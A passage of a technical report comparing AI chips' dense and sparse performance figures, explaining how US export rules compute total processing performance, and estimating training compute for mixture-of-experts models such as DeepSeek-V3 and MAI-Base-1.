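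Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, laptops and cars, also prefers dense rates. Its *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* explains that a processor with 50 dense TOPS could equally be sold as having 100 sparse TOPS. Qualcomm says its own figures are "usually" dense, so a buyer would still have to check each product. It also says that sparsity tends to lower accuracy and complicates development, and recommends reducing precision instead. Qualcomm sells tools for reducing precision, so it isn't neutral, but few developers have adopted 2:4 pruning, which supports its view.

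### What Google's SparseCore does

TPUs contain a unit called SparseCore, which looks up rows in tables and is unrelated to the doubled rates on other makers' data sheets. A recommendation system, for example, may store a list of numbers for each of a million products and need the lists for the three products a customer has just viewed. Engineers call the customer's input sparse because, written as a matrix row, it would have a million entries, all zeros except for three ones. Multiplying this row by the whole table would give the right answer but waste almost all the arithmetic, so the SparseCore fetches the three lists from memory instead.

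OpenXLA, a project that develops compilers for AI chips, describes the SparseCore as a processor for irregular memory access. Each TPU v4 has four, and each Trillium chip, from the generation before Ironwood, has two. On the TPU 8t, according to the electronics site All About Circuits, the SparseCore handles these lookups so that the units that multiply matrices don't have to wait for them. OpenXLA mentions a possible twofold speed-up from running the SparseCore and the matrix units at the same time, which can shorten a training step but does not raise the chip's peak rate.

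### A procedure for comparing chips

Four steps put the makers' figures on the same footing:

1. Choose one precision, preferably the one at which the model will run.
2. Take the dense rate at that precision from the maker's specifications.
3. Convert every figure to the same unit, such as one chip package or one rack.
4. Look for measured speeds on a similar model.

The first two steps require looking up each rate, because simple conversions often fail. Halving the precision doubles the speed on the MI355X, as expected, but moving from 16 bits to 8 multiplies the dense rate by 3.75 on the Trainium3, by 4 on the MI455X and by 4.4 on Rubin. Moving from 8 bits to 4 then doubles the rate on the MI455X and Rubin but leaves it unchanged on the Trainium3. Halving the sparse rate also gives the wrong dense rate for Rubin at 4 bits and for the Trainium3 at 16 bits.

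Even 4-bit speeds may not be exactly comparable between chips, because the number formats can differ. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so chips store a shared scale factor for each block of numbers. AMD uses blocks of 32, while NVIDIA's own format uses blocks of 16. SemiAnalysis expects the smaller blocks to make it easier to keep a model accurate. The table below ignores this difference.

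The choice of unit can change which chip ranks higher. AWS sells a system with 144 Trainium3 packages, and NVIDIA sells one with 72 Blackwell Ultra packages. In Tom's Hardware's comparison, the two systems have almost equal dense 8-bit speeds, at 362.5 PFLOP/s for AWS and 360 for NVIDIA, but Blackwell Ultra is about twice as fast per package. Counting the pieces of silicon inside the packages would not solve the problem, since both chips have two per package and other makers' chips may have more or fewer. A package is a reasonable unit for comparing designs, but someone renting or buying whole systems should compare the systems' speed, price and power consumption.

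In the same comparison, Tom's Hardware labels the 16-bit row "Dense" but includes a sparse figure in it. The row lists 164 PFLOP/s, marked "sparse" in brackets, for an older system with Trainium2 chips, and 42.9 PFLOP/s for a system with 64 Trainium3 chips. The dense 16-bit rate per chip hardly changed, going from 667 to 671 TFLOP/s, but a reader who overlooks the word in brackets would conclude that Amazon's new chips are about a quarter as fast as the old ones.

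The table applies the first three steps to six chips. All speeds are in PFLOP/s per package.

| Chip | Advertised speed | 4-bit dense | 8-bit dense | 16-bit dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 50 (4-bit sparse) | 35 | 17.5 | 4 |
| AMD MI455X | 40.3 (4-bit dense) | 40.3 | 20.1 | 5 |
| AMD MI355X | 20.1 (4-bit sparse, 2025 data sheet) | 10.1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 20 (4-bit sparse) | 15 | 5 | 2.5 |
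| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 (4-bit) | 12.6 | – | – |
| AWS Trainium3 | 2.5 (8-bit dense) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |

The rows are in order of advertised speed. Ranked by dense 4-bit speed, the MI455X overtakes Rubin, and the MI355X falls from third to fifth, behind Blackwell Ultra and the TPU 8t. At 8 and 16 bits, the MI355X and Blackwell Ultra are level. The gaps also depend heavily on precision. Blackwell Ultra is six times as fast as the Trainium3 at 4 bits but only twice as fast at 8, so a customer whose model needs 8-bit numbers would greatly overestimate Blackwell Ultra's lead from the 4-bit column.

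### When memory limits the speed

Ranking chips by peak rate, whether sparse or dense, can be seriously misleading because memory often limits speed, as it did on the DGX Spark. Qualcomm gives text generation as an example of work that depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory per second, rather than on TOPS.

Consider a dense model with 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, or 15 gigabytes in total, running on a Trainium3 or a TPU 8t. To generate one token for one user, the chip must read all 15 gigabytes and perform 60 billion operations. The Trainium3's bandwidth is 4.9 terabytes per second and the TPU 8t's is 6.5. Ignoring everything except the weights, the times are:

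| Task | Limit | Trainium3 | TPU 8t |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token for one user | Reading the weights | 3.1 ms | 2.3 ms |
| One token for one user | Arithmetic | 0.02 ms | 0.005 ms |
| Prompt of 4,000 tokens | Reading the weights | 3.1 ms | 2.3 ms |
| Prompt of 4,000 tokens | Arithmetic | 95 ms | 19 ms |

A chip's speed is limited by the slower of two processes, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic. For a single user's next token, reading the weights is slower, so the TPU 8t is only a third faster than the Trainium3, although its peak rate is five times as high. For the long prompt, the arithmetic is slower, and the TPU 8t is five times as fast. Arithmetic becomes the slower process at about 130 tokens at a time on the Trainium3 and 480 on the TPU 8t. Peak rates are therefore a fair guide to speed for training, long prompts and servers with many simultaneous users, but a poor guide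 to how quickly a chip can serve a few users.

By peak rate alone, Google's TPU 8i, a chip for running finished models, would look like a worse version of its training chip, the TPU 8t. According to heise online, the TPU 8i has a lower 4-bit peak (10.1 PFLOP/s against 12.6) but nearly a third more memory bandwidth. AWS's Trainium3 has the same 16-bit peak as its predecessor but 1.7 times the bandwidth, so a 16-bit model limited by memory could run up to 1.7 times as fast. In December 2026 AWS also presented the Trainium3SR, which *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (Schilling, 2026) describes as an SRAM chip. SRAM is fast memory on the processor itself.

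Sparse rates don't solve this problem. A comparison should list memory bandwidth next to the dense rate, and the NVIDIA and AMD specifications provide both. The MI455X also leads Rubin in bandwidth, with 23.3 terabytes per second against 19.2.

### How surveys choose their figures

Independent collections of chip data save readers from searching dozens of data sheets, but they don't all distinguish sparse speeds from dense ones. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest, collects published peak speeds and power consumption for more than a hundred products, including Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C and Cerebras's CS-3, and plots one against the other.

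Their chart marks the precision of each rate and whether it belongs to a chip, a card or a whole system. This matters for Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire wafer of silicon and appears in the survey only as a system. The chart plots speed against power, so the choice between chip, card and system makes less difference. Eight chips have about eight times the speed of one and draw about eight times the power, which keeps the ratio roughly the same. But Reuther and colleagues do not explain whether they use sparse or dense rates. They take their figures from company benchmarks, research papers and the trade press, so a sparse rate could easily end up beside a dense one. Anyone using the survey to compare two particular chips would need to check both against the makers' specifications. An error of a factor of two hardly matters for the survey's main purpose, which is to sort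 products ranging from tiny sensors to data-centre systems on a logarithmic scale.

SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X*, an entry in its database of inference tests, gives rates labelled "dense" of 10,066 TFLOP/s at 4 bits and 5,033 at 8. It also gives the memory bandwidth and live measurements of the chip at work. This combination is the most useful for a buyer, because equal peak rates often don't mean equal speeds. The H100 and AMD's older MI300X each have the same dense rate in both common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, but each ran at different speeds in the two formats when SemiAnalysis tested them. SemiAnalysis also predicted in 2025 that the MI355X would be at least 20% slower at 6 bits than at 4, despite identical peak rates, because the chip would reach its power limit first.

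## How do US export rules count sparse operations?

The US government counts the dense rate. Its export controls measure an AI chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. TPP excludes multiplications that the chip skips. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and its sparse rate would give 31,664. The H100 is far above the main limit of 4,800 by either measure, but NVIDIA has designed several chips for China whose TPP is less than 2% below a limit, and all of them would exceed that limit if sparse rates counted.

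### The formula and the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. Its limit for operations times bits was already 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links but the same arithmetic speed. The calculation was also awkward because it used four separate paragraphs for different kinds of circuit. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts in both export law and semiconductors could fully understand the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) disagreed, but in October 2023 it replaced the four paragraphs with a simpler calculation. It also dropped the condition about links, which ended the A800's exemption.

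The formula, as it stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and the 2 turns multiply-accumulates into operations. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication, so a unit that multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs counts at 8 bits.

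An exporter can multiply the dense rate on the data sheet by the number of bits, which for the A100 gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The data sheet rate already includes the factor of 2, so doubling it would give twice the right answer.

If a chip works at several precisions, the rules use its highest TPP. The choice of precision makes little difference for the A100 and H100, where halving the bits doubles the rate, but it matters for newer chips. Blackwell Ultra has a TPP of 40,000 at 16 bits (2,500 × 16) and at 8 bits (5,000 × 8), but 60,000 at 4 bits (15,000 × 4). Rubin has 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at both 8 and 4 bits.

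A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer replace one powerful chip with several small ones. The rules therefore also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. (The area includes only logic made with non-planar transistors, the kind used in advanced manufacturing.) Entry 3A090 of the control list combines the two measures:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
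|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,800 and 200 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 9, so paragraph a.2 covers it. If the same circuits were spread over 600 square millimetres, the density would be 3 and the chip would fall outside the entry. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards, are exempt from all four paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800.

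### The highest claim and the dense rate

The technical notes to the entry contain two instructions that seem to conflict. Under the first, exporters are to assume the highest rate "the manufacturer claims in annual or brochure" (presumably a slip for "a manual or brochure"). The H100's data sheet lists only sparse rates, so the highest claimed rate would be 3,958 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, giving a TPP of 31,664. But under the second, in the next paragraph of the notes, the TPP values for chips that can process both sparse and dense matrices are those "for processing of dense matrices (e.g., without sparsity)".

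The sensible reading is that the specific instruction limits the general one, so an exporter looks for the highest dense rate, even if the brochure features a larger number or gives the dense rate only in a footnote. For the H100, 1,979 is the dense rate at 8 bits but the sparse rate at 16 bits, so multiplying it by 16 instead of 8 gives the wrong TPP. Blackwell Ultra's dense rate is more than half its sparse rate, so halving the sparse rate would give 10,000 × 4 = 40,000, a third less than the correct 60,000.

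The wording leaves a small puzzle about chips that process only sparse matrices, because the dense-rate sentence applies to chips that process both kinds. Few such chips can exist, however. Suppose that a chip accepted weights only in the 2:4 pattern. A programmer could still split a dense group of four into two sparse ones:

```
 7   1  -2   5     =     7   0   0   5     +     0   1  -2   0
```

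The chip would process the two parts in turn and add the results, so it can process dense matrices at half its sparse speed.

Rubin is a harder case because it can make its own zeros at run time. A strict regulator could therefore argue that its 50 PFLOP/s is a speed for processing dense matrices. NVIDIA labels the 50 PFLOP/s figure sparse and the 35 PFLOP/s figure dense. Following those labels fits the words "without sparsity" better than the strict reading does, and gives a TPP of 140,000 rather than 200,000.

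Another entry, 3A991.p, doesn't mention sparsity. It covers chips of 8 TOPS or more, regardless of bit length, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's notes to it only define TOPS as twice MacTOPS. A chip with 5 dense TOPS and 10 sparse TOPS might or might not be covered. One argument for using the dense rate is that MacTOPS measures computation, and the chip doesn't compute the multiplications it skips. An argument for the sparse rate is that, according to the notes, twice MacTOPS may match the TOPS on a data sheet, which is often a sparse figure. A lawyer could also argue that the Bureau left sparsity out of the entry deliberately. The question affects only weak chips, and only under anti-terrorism controls, which restrict exports to far fewer destinations than entry 3A090 does.

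The control list still contained the sentence about dense rates in August 2026. The rule that followed in November changed who needs a licence, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists no change to the formula among the rule's main changes. The note to a US chip tariff also defines TPP in almost the same words, including the reference to dense matrices, according to a customs broker's copy published by Gomsa (2026).

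### Chips cut to fit

NVIDIA's chips for China are a good check on how the industry reads the rule. The H20 is a data-centre chip based on the H100, while the RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D are slower versions of gaming cards. NVIDIA rates the H20 at a dense 296 TFLOP/s at 8 bits. For the gaming cards, it advertises sparse rates, which it calls "AI TOPS". These are 1,177 for the RTX 4090 D at 8 bits and 2,375 for the RTX 5090 D at 4 bits, twice the cards' dense rates.

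| Chip | Dense rate | TPP by dense rate | TPP by sparse rate | Limit that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 4,736 | 2,400 |
| RTX 4090 D | 588.5 at 8 bits | 4,708 | 9,416 | 4,800 |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,187.5 at 4 bits | 4,750 | 9,500 | 4,800 |

All three are just under the 4,800 limit by their dense rates and at about twice the limit by their sparse rates. The size of the cuts is even better evidence that the rules count dense rates. The standard RTX 4090 is rated at 1,321 AI TOPS, which gives it a dense TPP of 5,284. NVIDIA had to cut its speed by at least 9.2% to get below 4,800, and cut it by 10.9%. The standard RTX 5090 is rated at 3,352 AI TOPS, which gives it a dense TPP of 6,704. It needed a cut of at least 28.4%, and NVIDIA cut it by 29.1%. If sparse rates counted, the RTX 4090 would have a TPP of 10,568, and a 10.9% cut would have left it well above the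 limit.

The gaming cards also depend on the exemption for chips outside data centres. The RTX 4090 D has about 609 square millimetres of silicon, which gives it a performance density of 7.7. A data-centre chip with the same performance and silicon area would fall under paragraph a.2.

The H20 has no such exemption, so its density must also stay below the limit. It has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, which gives it a density of 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. A chip with the same speed on less than 740 square millimetres would have reached 3.2, and paragraph b.2 would have covered it. NVIDIA therefore had to build a large, expensive chip and leave most of its arithmetic units switched off. At sparse rates, the H20 would have a TPP of 4,736 and a density of 5.8, and paragraph b.1 would cover it.

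The H20 also shows that TPP can be a poor measure of a chip's speed at some tasks. Its TPP is 15% of the H100's, but it reads from memory at 4 terabytes per second, against the H100's 3.35. Memory speed usually limits text generation for a single user, so the H20 is the faster chip for this task. It reads a 15-gigabyte model in about 3.8 milliseconds, while the H100 takes about 4.5. The H20 was made slow enough to export without a licence, but in April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it would need one to sell the chip to China, and extended the requirement to other chips with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. Counting sparse operations would have made the H20 subject to the licence requirement earlier, but for a reason unrelated to the memory bandwidth that made it useful.

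### The January 2026 ceiling

Licence applications for China had faced a presumption of denial since the 2023 rule. In January 2026 the bureau moved some data-centre chips to case-by-case review. Their TPP must be below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), uses entry 3A090's definition of TPP and gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. Exporters must also meet other conditions, including that shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

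The rule's two example chips fall below its TPP ceiling only if TPP is calculated from dense rates. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is also 15,832. AMD rates the MI325X at 2,615 TFLOP/s dense at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of about 20,920, less than half a percent below the ceiling. With sparse rates, the H200's TPP would be 31,664 and the MI325X's about 41,840, so the rule would exclude both.

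By the same arithmetic, the ordinary Blackwell chip has a TPP of 40,000, well over the TPP limit. Amazon's Trainium3 is under both technical limits, with a memory bandwidth of 4,900 gigabytes per second and a TPP of about 20,100, based on its dense rate of 2,517 TFLOP/s at 8 bits. Counting its sparse rate of 2,517 TFLOP/s at 16 bits instead would double its TPP to about 40,300, close to Blackwell's.

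The bandwidth limit partly addresses the problem with the H20, because it restricts how fast a chip can generate text for a few users. It counts bandwidth to all the memory chips connected to the processor, inside or outside the package.

### Counting chips by the data centre

The rules above apply to chips that cross a border. A Chinese company could also rent time on chips in another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau took the position in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and repeated it in 2014.

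From 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also rescinds most of an unenforced 2025 framework, including a control on model weights.

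The threshold for "significant" is an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. According to Morrison Foerster, it also applies across linked data centres that share resources and balance work between them, so an operator can't stay below it just by spreading chips over several buildings. The firm advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and how the rule combines sites.

Assuming that TPP has the same meaning here as in entry 3A090, the number of H100s that stay within the threshold is

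12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96,

so 757 chips are within it and 758 exceed it, by 656 points. With sparse rates the limit would be 378. The result for chip number 758 depends on rounding. An exporter who used the 16-bit rate of 989 TFLOP/s would get a TPP of 15,824 per chip, and 758 chips would come to 11,994,592, just inside. The highest value counts, so the 8-bit figure is the right one, but nobody should plan a data centre with a margin of one chip.

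The next table gives the largest number of chips within the threshold for later NVIDIA designs as well:

| Chip | TPP by dense rate | Chips allowed | TPP by sparse rate | Chips if sparse rates counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 31,664 | 378 |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 300 | 80,000 | 150 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 200 | 80,000 | 150 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | 200,000 | 60 |

NVIDIA sells Rubin in racks of 72. A full rack has an aggregate TPP of 10.1 million by dense rates and 14.4 million by sparse rates, and a data centre can rent a whole rack to a Chinese customer without a licence only if dense rates are the ones that count. A rack of 72 AMD MI455X chips, at 11.6 million by dense rates, could also be rented without a licence on that basis.

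An earlier rule independently supports the dense reading. The framework of January 2025, which the bureau never enforced, would have limited many countries to 790,000,000 TPP each. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes this as roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The quota works out to 49,899 H100s at their dense TPP and 24,949 at their sparse TPP, so whoever drew it up was evidently thinking of H100s at their dense rate.

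TPP measures speed, so the new threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 TFLOP/s. Chips running at that peak for a year would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the amount at which European oversight of a model begins. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak rate, but a customer below the threshold could still do substantial training over a long period. A customer that briefly rented 2,000 H100s to serve a finished model would exceed the threshold.

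### Chips built for sparse work

The dense rule's weakness is that a designer could devote little silicon to arithmetic and a lot to skipping operations, which don't count, and produce a chip with a low TPP that runs pruned models very fast. NVIDIA's 2:4 pattern limits this advantage to a factor of two. Trainium3 gains more than that from sparsity at 16 bits, but counting its sparse speed would still only double its TPP, because its dense 8-bit rate is already high.

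The Antoum chip from the Chinese company Moffett AI, presented at the Hot Chips conference in 2022, takes the idea much further. It supports sparsity of up to 32 times, so as few as one weight in 32 remains. Moffett advertised a sparse rate of roughly 940 TOPS at 8 bits. Dividing by 32 gives a dense rate of about 29 TOPS and a TPP of about 235, less than a sixth of the lowest limit in entry 3A090. Using the sparse rate would give a TPP of about 7,500, about 50% more than the A100's.

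These chips can be fast in real use and still have a TPP far below the limit. Moffett reported that in the 2022 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, a card with three of them classified about 1.2 times as many images per second as a single H100. By dense rates, the three chips together have a TPP of around 700, against 15,832 for the H100.

The comparison is less alarming than it looks because the task was image classification with ResNet-50, an old network with many more weights than it needs, and Moffett entered a division that lets participants alter the model. Removing 31 of every 32 weights from a large language model without seriously damaging it would be much harder. Such a chip would also be of little use for training or for mixture-of-experts models, whose active experts are dense.

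Other rules would catch some large sparse chips. A foundry that makes an advanced logic chip for someone else must presume that the chip falls under paragraph a and is meant for data centres. An approved or authorised designer can overcome this presumption by attesting to the chip's TPP and performance density. Another way to overcome it depends on the number of transistors, with a general limit of 30 billion. In November 2026 the bureau narrowed the options further for designers in certain countries. Transistors used for skipping zeros count in full towards the 30 billion, although the skipped operations don't count towards TPP. But an approved designer can still attest to a low TPP based on the dense definition, so some large sparse chips could escape the presumption.

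The gap matters little as long as the most capable models need dense arithmetic, but it would matter a great deal if a developer found a way to make a leading language model with nine-tenths of its weights set to zero. Developers limited to chips with a low dense rate have the most reason to look for such a method, so low interest in pruning among customers who can buy unrestricted chips is only weak evidence of what restricted customers will do.

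### Is the dense rate the right one to count?

The technical notes don't explain why they use the dense rate, but there are several good reasons to. For the great majority of models, the dense rate is the one that limits the chip. It describes the arithmetic the chip actually carries out, and Qualcomm calls it "the true hardware performance of the processing unit". Anyone can check it from the number of units and the clock speed, as with the A100 above. A sparse rate also requires choosing which pattern of zeros to assume. The ratio of sparse to dense is 1.33 for Blackwell Ultra, 2 for the H100, 3.75 for Trainium3 at 16 bits and 32 for Antoum, so a limit on sparse rates would treat chips with the same dense speed very differently.

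Counting sparse operations would also create a new way around the limits. If data-centre chips had to stay below a TPP of 2,400, a chip with a 2:4 sparse mode could have a dense TPP of at most 1,199, while one without it could have 2,399. A maker could remove the sparse mode, which few customers use, and ship a chip with twice the dense speed. When only dense operations count, removing the mode gains the maker nothing.

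The main argument against the dense rule is that it assumes people use chips in a particular way, and that changes over time. If Rubin's run-time sparsity preserves accuracy across most models, users will get more speed than the dense rate suggests without pruning their models. The rule would then undercount a capability built into the chip.

Export regulators have faced a change like this before. Until 2006 the United States controlled exports of high-performance computers by a measure called composite theoretical performance. As designs changed, it ranked some computers above more useful ones. In April 2006 the bureau replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which counts floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and multiplies each processor's rate by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for others.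 A vector machine with a peak of one TFLOP/s therefore scores 0.9, while a non-vector machine with the same peak scores 0.3. The threshold at the time was 0.75, so only the vector machine exceeded it.

TPP counts every multiplication the chip performs and none that it skips. A regulator could give skipped multiplications a partial weight, for example by adding a tenth of the difference between the sparse and dense rates. That would raise the TPP of Antoum, the most specialised sparse chip, from 235 to about 960, still well below the 1,600 threshold. But even smaller weights would affect chips that are now just below a threshold. The H20 would exceed 2,400 with any weight above 1.4%, and the RTX 5090 D would exceed 4,800 with any weight above 1.1%. A weight of 0.4% would be enough to put the MI325X, which the January rule names as eligible, over its threshold.

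## Which parameters count towards the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model?

Only the active ones count. Export rules measure how fast chips can work, but comparisons between models usually rest on the total work of a training run, which analysts estimate with the formula

C = 6ND.

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. For a dense model, N is the total number of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has both a total number of parameters and a smaller number that are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Using the total as N makes the estimate of C about 18 times too high.

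### Where the 6 comes from

Two of the six operations are a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass. The other four are in the backward pass, which computes two gradients for every layer. The gradient for the layer's inputs is passed back to the previous layer, and the gradient for the layer's weights is used to update them. Computing each gradient takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one. DeepSeek (2024) lists the same three multiplications in its description of how it trained DeepSeek-V3.

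The small matrix multiplication from the start of this report had two tokens, three inputs per token and two outputs. Training on it would take:

```
                                   sizes             FLOP
forward:   outputs                 (2×3) × (3×2)      24
backward:  errors for the inputs   (2×2) × (2×3)      24
backward:  weight corrections      (3×2) × (2×2)      24
total                                                 72
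```

The formula gives the same answer, since six operations for each of six weights and two tokens make 72.

The training program also updates the weights after each batch of tokens, and in this step every stored parameter counts, including those of rarely chosen experts. But the update happens once per batch, not once per token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 962 billion total parameters, trained in batches of 134 million tokens. Even at 20 operations per stored parameter, the update would add less than a millionth to the arithmetic of each batch.

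### Inside one layer

When the router does not select an expert for a token, the computer can skip the expert's forward multiplication and both backward ones. The expert added nothing to the output, so a small change in its weights would not have changed the error. This skips all six operations per parameter, so N has to be the number of active parameters.

Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, list the parameters of DeepSeek-V3 part by part. A typical layer has 256 experts from which the router picks eight, called routed experts, and one shared expert that processes every token. With six operations per parameter used, the layer's training compute is:

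| Part of the layer | Parameters stored (millions) | Parameters used for one token (millions) | Training FLOP for one token (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 187 | 187 | 1,123 |
| Router | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Shared expert | 44 | 44 | 264 |
| 256 routed experts | 11,274 | 352 | 2,114 |
| Whole layer | 11,507 | 585 | 3,512 |

The 248 experts that the router does not select hold 95% of the layer's parameters but add nothing to the arithmetic. Attention holds less than 2% of the parameters but accounts for almost a third of the arithmetic.

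DeepSeek-V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers. Its first three layers instead have an ordinary feed-forward part as large as the nine experts each token uses in the other layers, so the work per token is nearly the same in every layer. The 61 layers together use 35.7 billion parameters per token. A final matrix, which scores each of the 129,280 tokens that could come next, adds 0.9 billion. The total is 36.6 billion, which rounds to the 37 billion DeepSeek reports.

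### More experts, same compute

Suppose that 1,000 tokens pass through the toy layer described earlier, which uses two of its eight experts for each token. The router makes 2,000 assignments, so each expert processes 250 tokens on average. With 64 experts, each would process about 31, but the router would still make 2,000 assignments and the amount of arithmetic would be the same.

Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, give a formula for this. Their models, built at Meta, have experts in every other layer and use two of them per token. For T training tokens, l layers, token lists of h numbers, texts of s tokens and a vocabulary of V, the compute is

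96Tlh² × (1 + s/6h + V/16lh) + 32Tlh².

Everything before the final 32Tlh² is the compute of a dense model with the same dimensions, including the layers' parameters, the comparisons between tokens in attention (s/6h) and the output matrix (V/16lh). The final 32Tlh² is the compute for the second chosen expert. The formula doesn't include the number of experts, and Artetxe and colleagues state that the result is "independent of the number of experts".

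The paper's largest model has 512 experts in each expert layer and 1.1 trillion parameters in total. By the formula, training it on 300 billion tokens took 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The matching dense model has 6.7 billion parameters and took 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The larger model has about 160 times as many parameters but needed only about 30% more compute. Doubling the number of experts would have brought it to 2.2 trillion parameters without changing the compute given by the formula. Using three experts per token instead of two would have added another 32Tlh² FLOP.

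The result is slightly inexact because the router needs a row of weights for every expert. Artetxe and colleagues treat these weights as negligible. In their largest model, the routers have about 34 million parameters, 0.4% of the active ones. In a model with a hundred times as many experts and routers of the same design, the routers would be too large to ignore.

### DeepSeek-V3 and MAI-Base-1

DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The two parameter counts give

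6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (active),

6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP (total).

The second figure, 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, is an error rather than the result of a different convention. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who work at DeepSeek, put the model's training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, which comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole run. Counting total parameters would instead give 4,026 billion FLOP per token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, a 2025 summary, separately arrives at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP with its own scaling formulas. The hardware also rules out the higher figure, because DeepSeek's chips would have had to run at about three times their dense 8-bit peak to perform that many operations in the chip-hours it reports.

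Using total parameters can reverse a comparison. It would make DeepSeek-V3 appear to need more training compute per token than Meta's dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters, at 4,026 billion FLOP against about 2,430 billion. Zhao and colleagues count about a tenth as much compute per token for DeepSeek-V3 as for the Llama model. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) shows the same pattern across many models in a chart of forward operations per token against total parameters. Dense models lie along the line of two operations per parameter, and mixture-of-experts models fall far below it.

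The gap is even wider for MAI-Base-1, which Microsoft trained from scratch and then developed into MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft usually rounds its size to 35 billion active parameters and 1 trillion in total, but a table in the technical report gives 34.7 billion and 962 billion. The router picks eight of 512 experts, and there are no shared experts.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | 6ND, active | 6ND, total |
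|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 34.7 billion | 962 billion | 30 trillion | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

For MAI-Base-1, counting total parameters instead of active ones gives a training compute estimate 28 times the correct one. The correct estimate is below both 10^25 and 10^26, the thresholds mentioned at the start of this report, and the incorrect estimate is above both.

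The layer sizes that Microsoft AI publishes confirm the count of 34.7 billion active parameters. The model has 78 layers, and every second one has experts. Attention accounts for 11.7 billion parameters, the ordinary feed-forward parts for 5.2 billion and the eight chosen experts for 14.7 billion. The matrices that shorten each token's list of numbers before it reaches the experts and lengthen it again afterwards have 1.6 billion, the vocabulary matrix has 1.3 billion and the routers have 0.1 billion. Before rounding, these add up to 34.7 billion. Counting all 512 experts instead of eight gives 962 billion.

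The 30 trillion tokens used for D cover only the main training phase. Microsoft then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code. Including these tokens raises the estimate by 12% to 7.0 × 10^24. This figure excludes the later reinforcement learning that turned MAI-Base-1 into MAI-Thinking-1. 6ND does not describe that stage well, because the model also generates text to learn from, which takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token.

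### What the formula leaves out

**Attention over long texts.** The largest omission is usually the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which involve no parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, units that make these comparisons in parallel. For each pair of tokens, a head performs 192 multiply-accumulates to calculate a score and 128 more to apply it. One pair takes about 15 million FLOP across all heads and 61 layers, including the backward pass.

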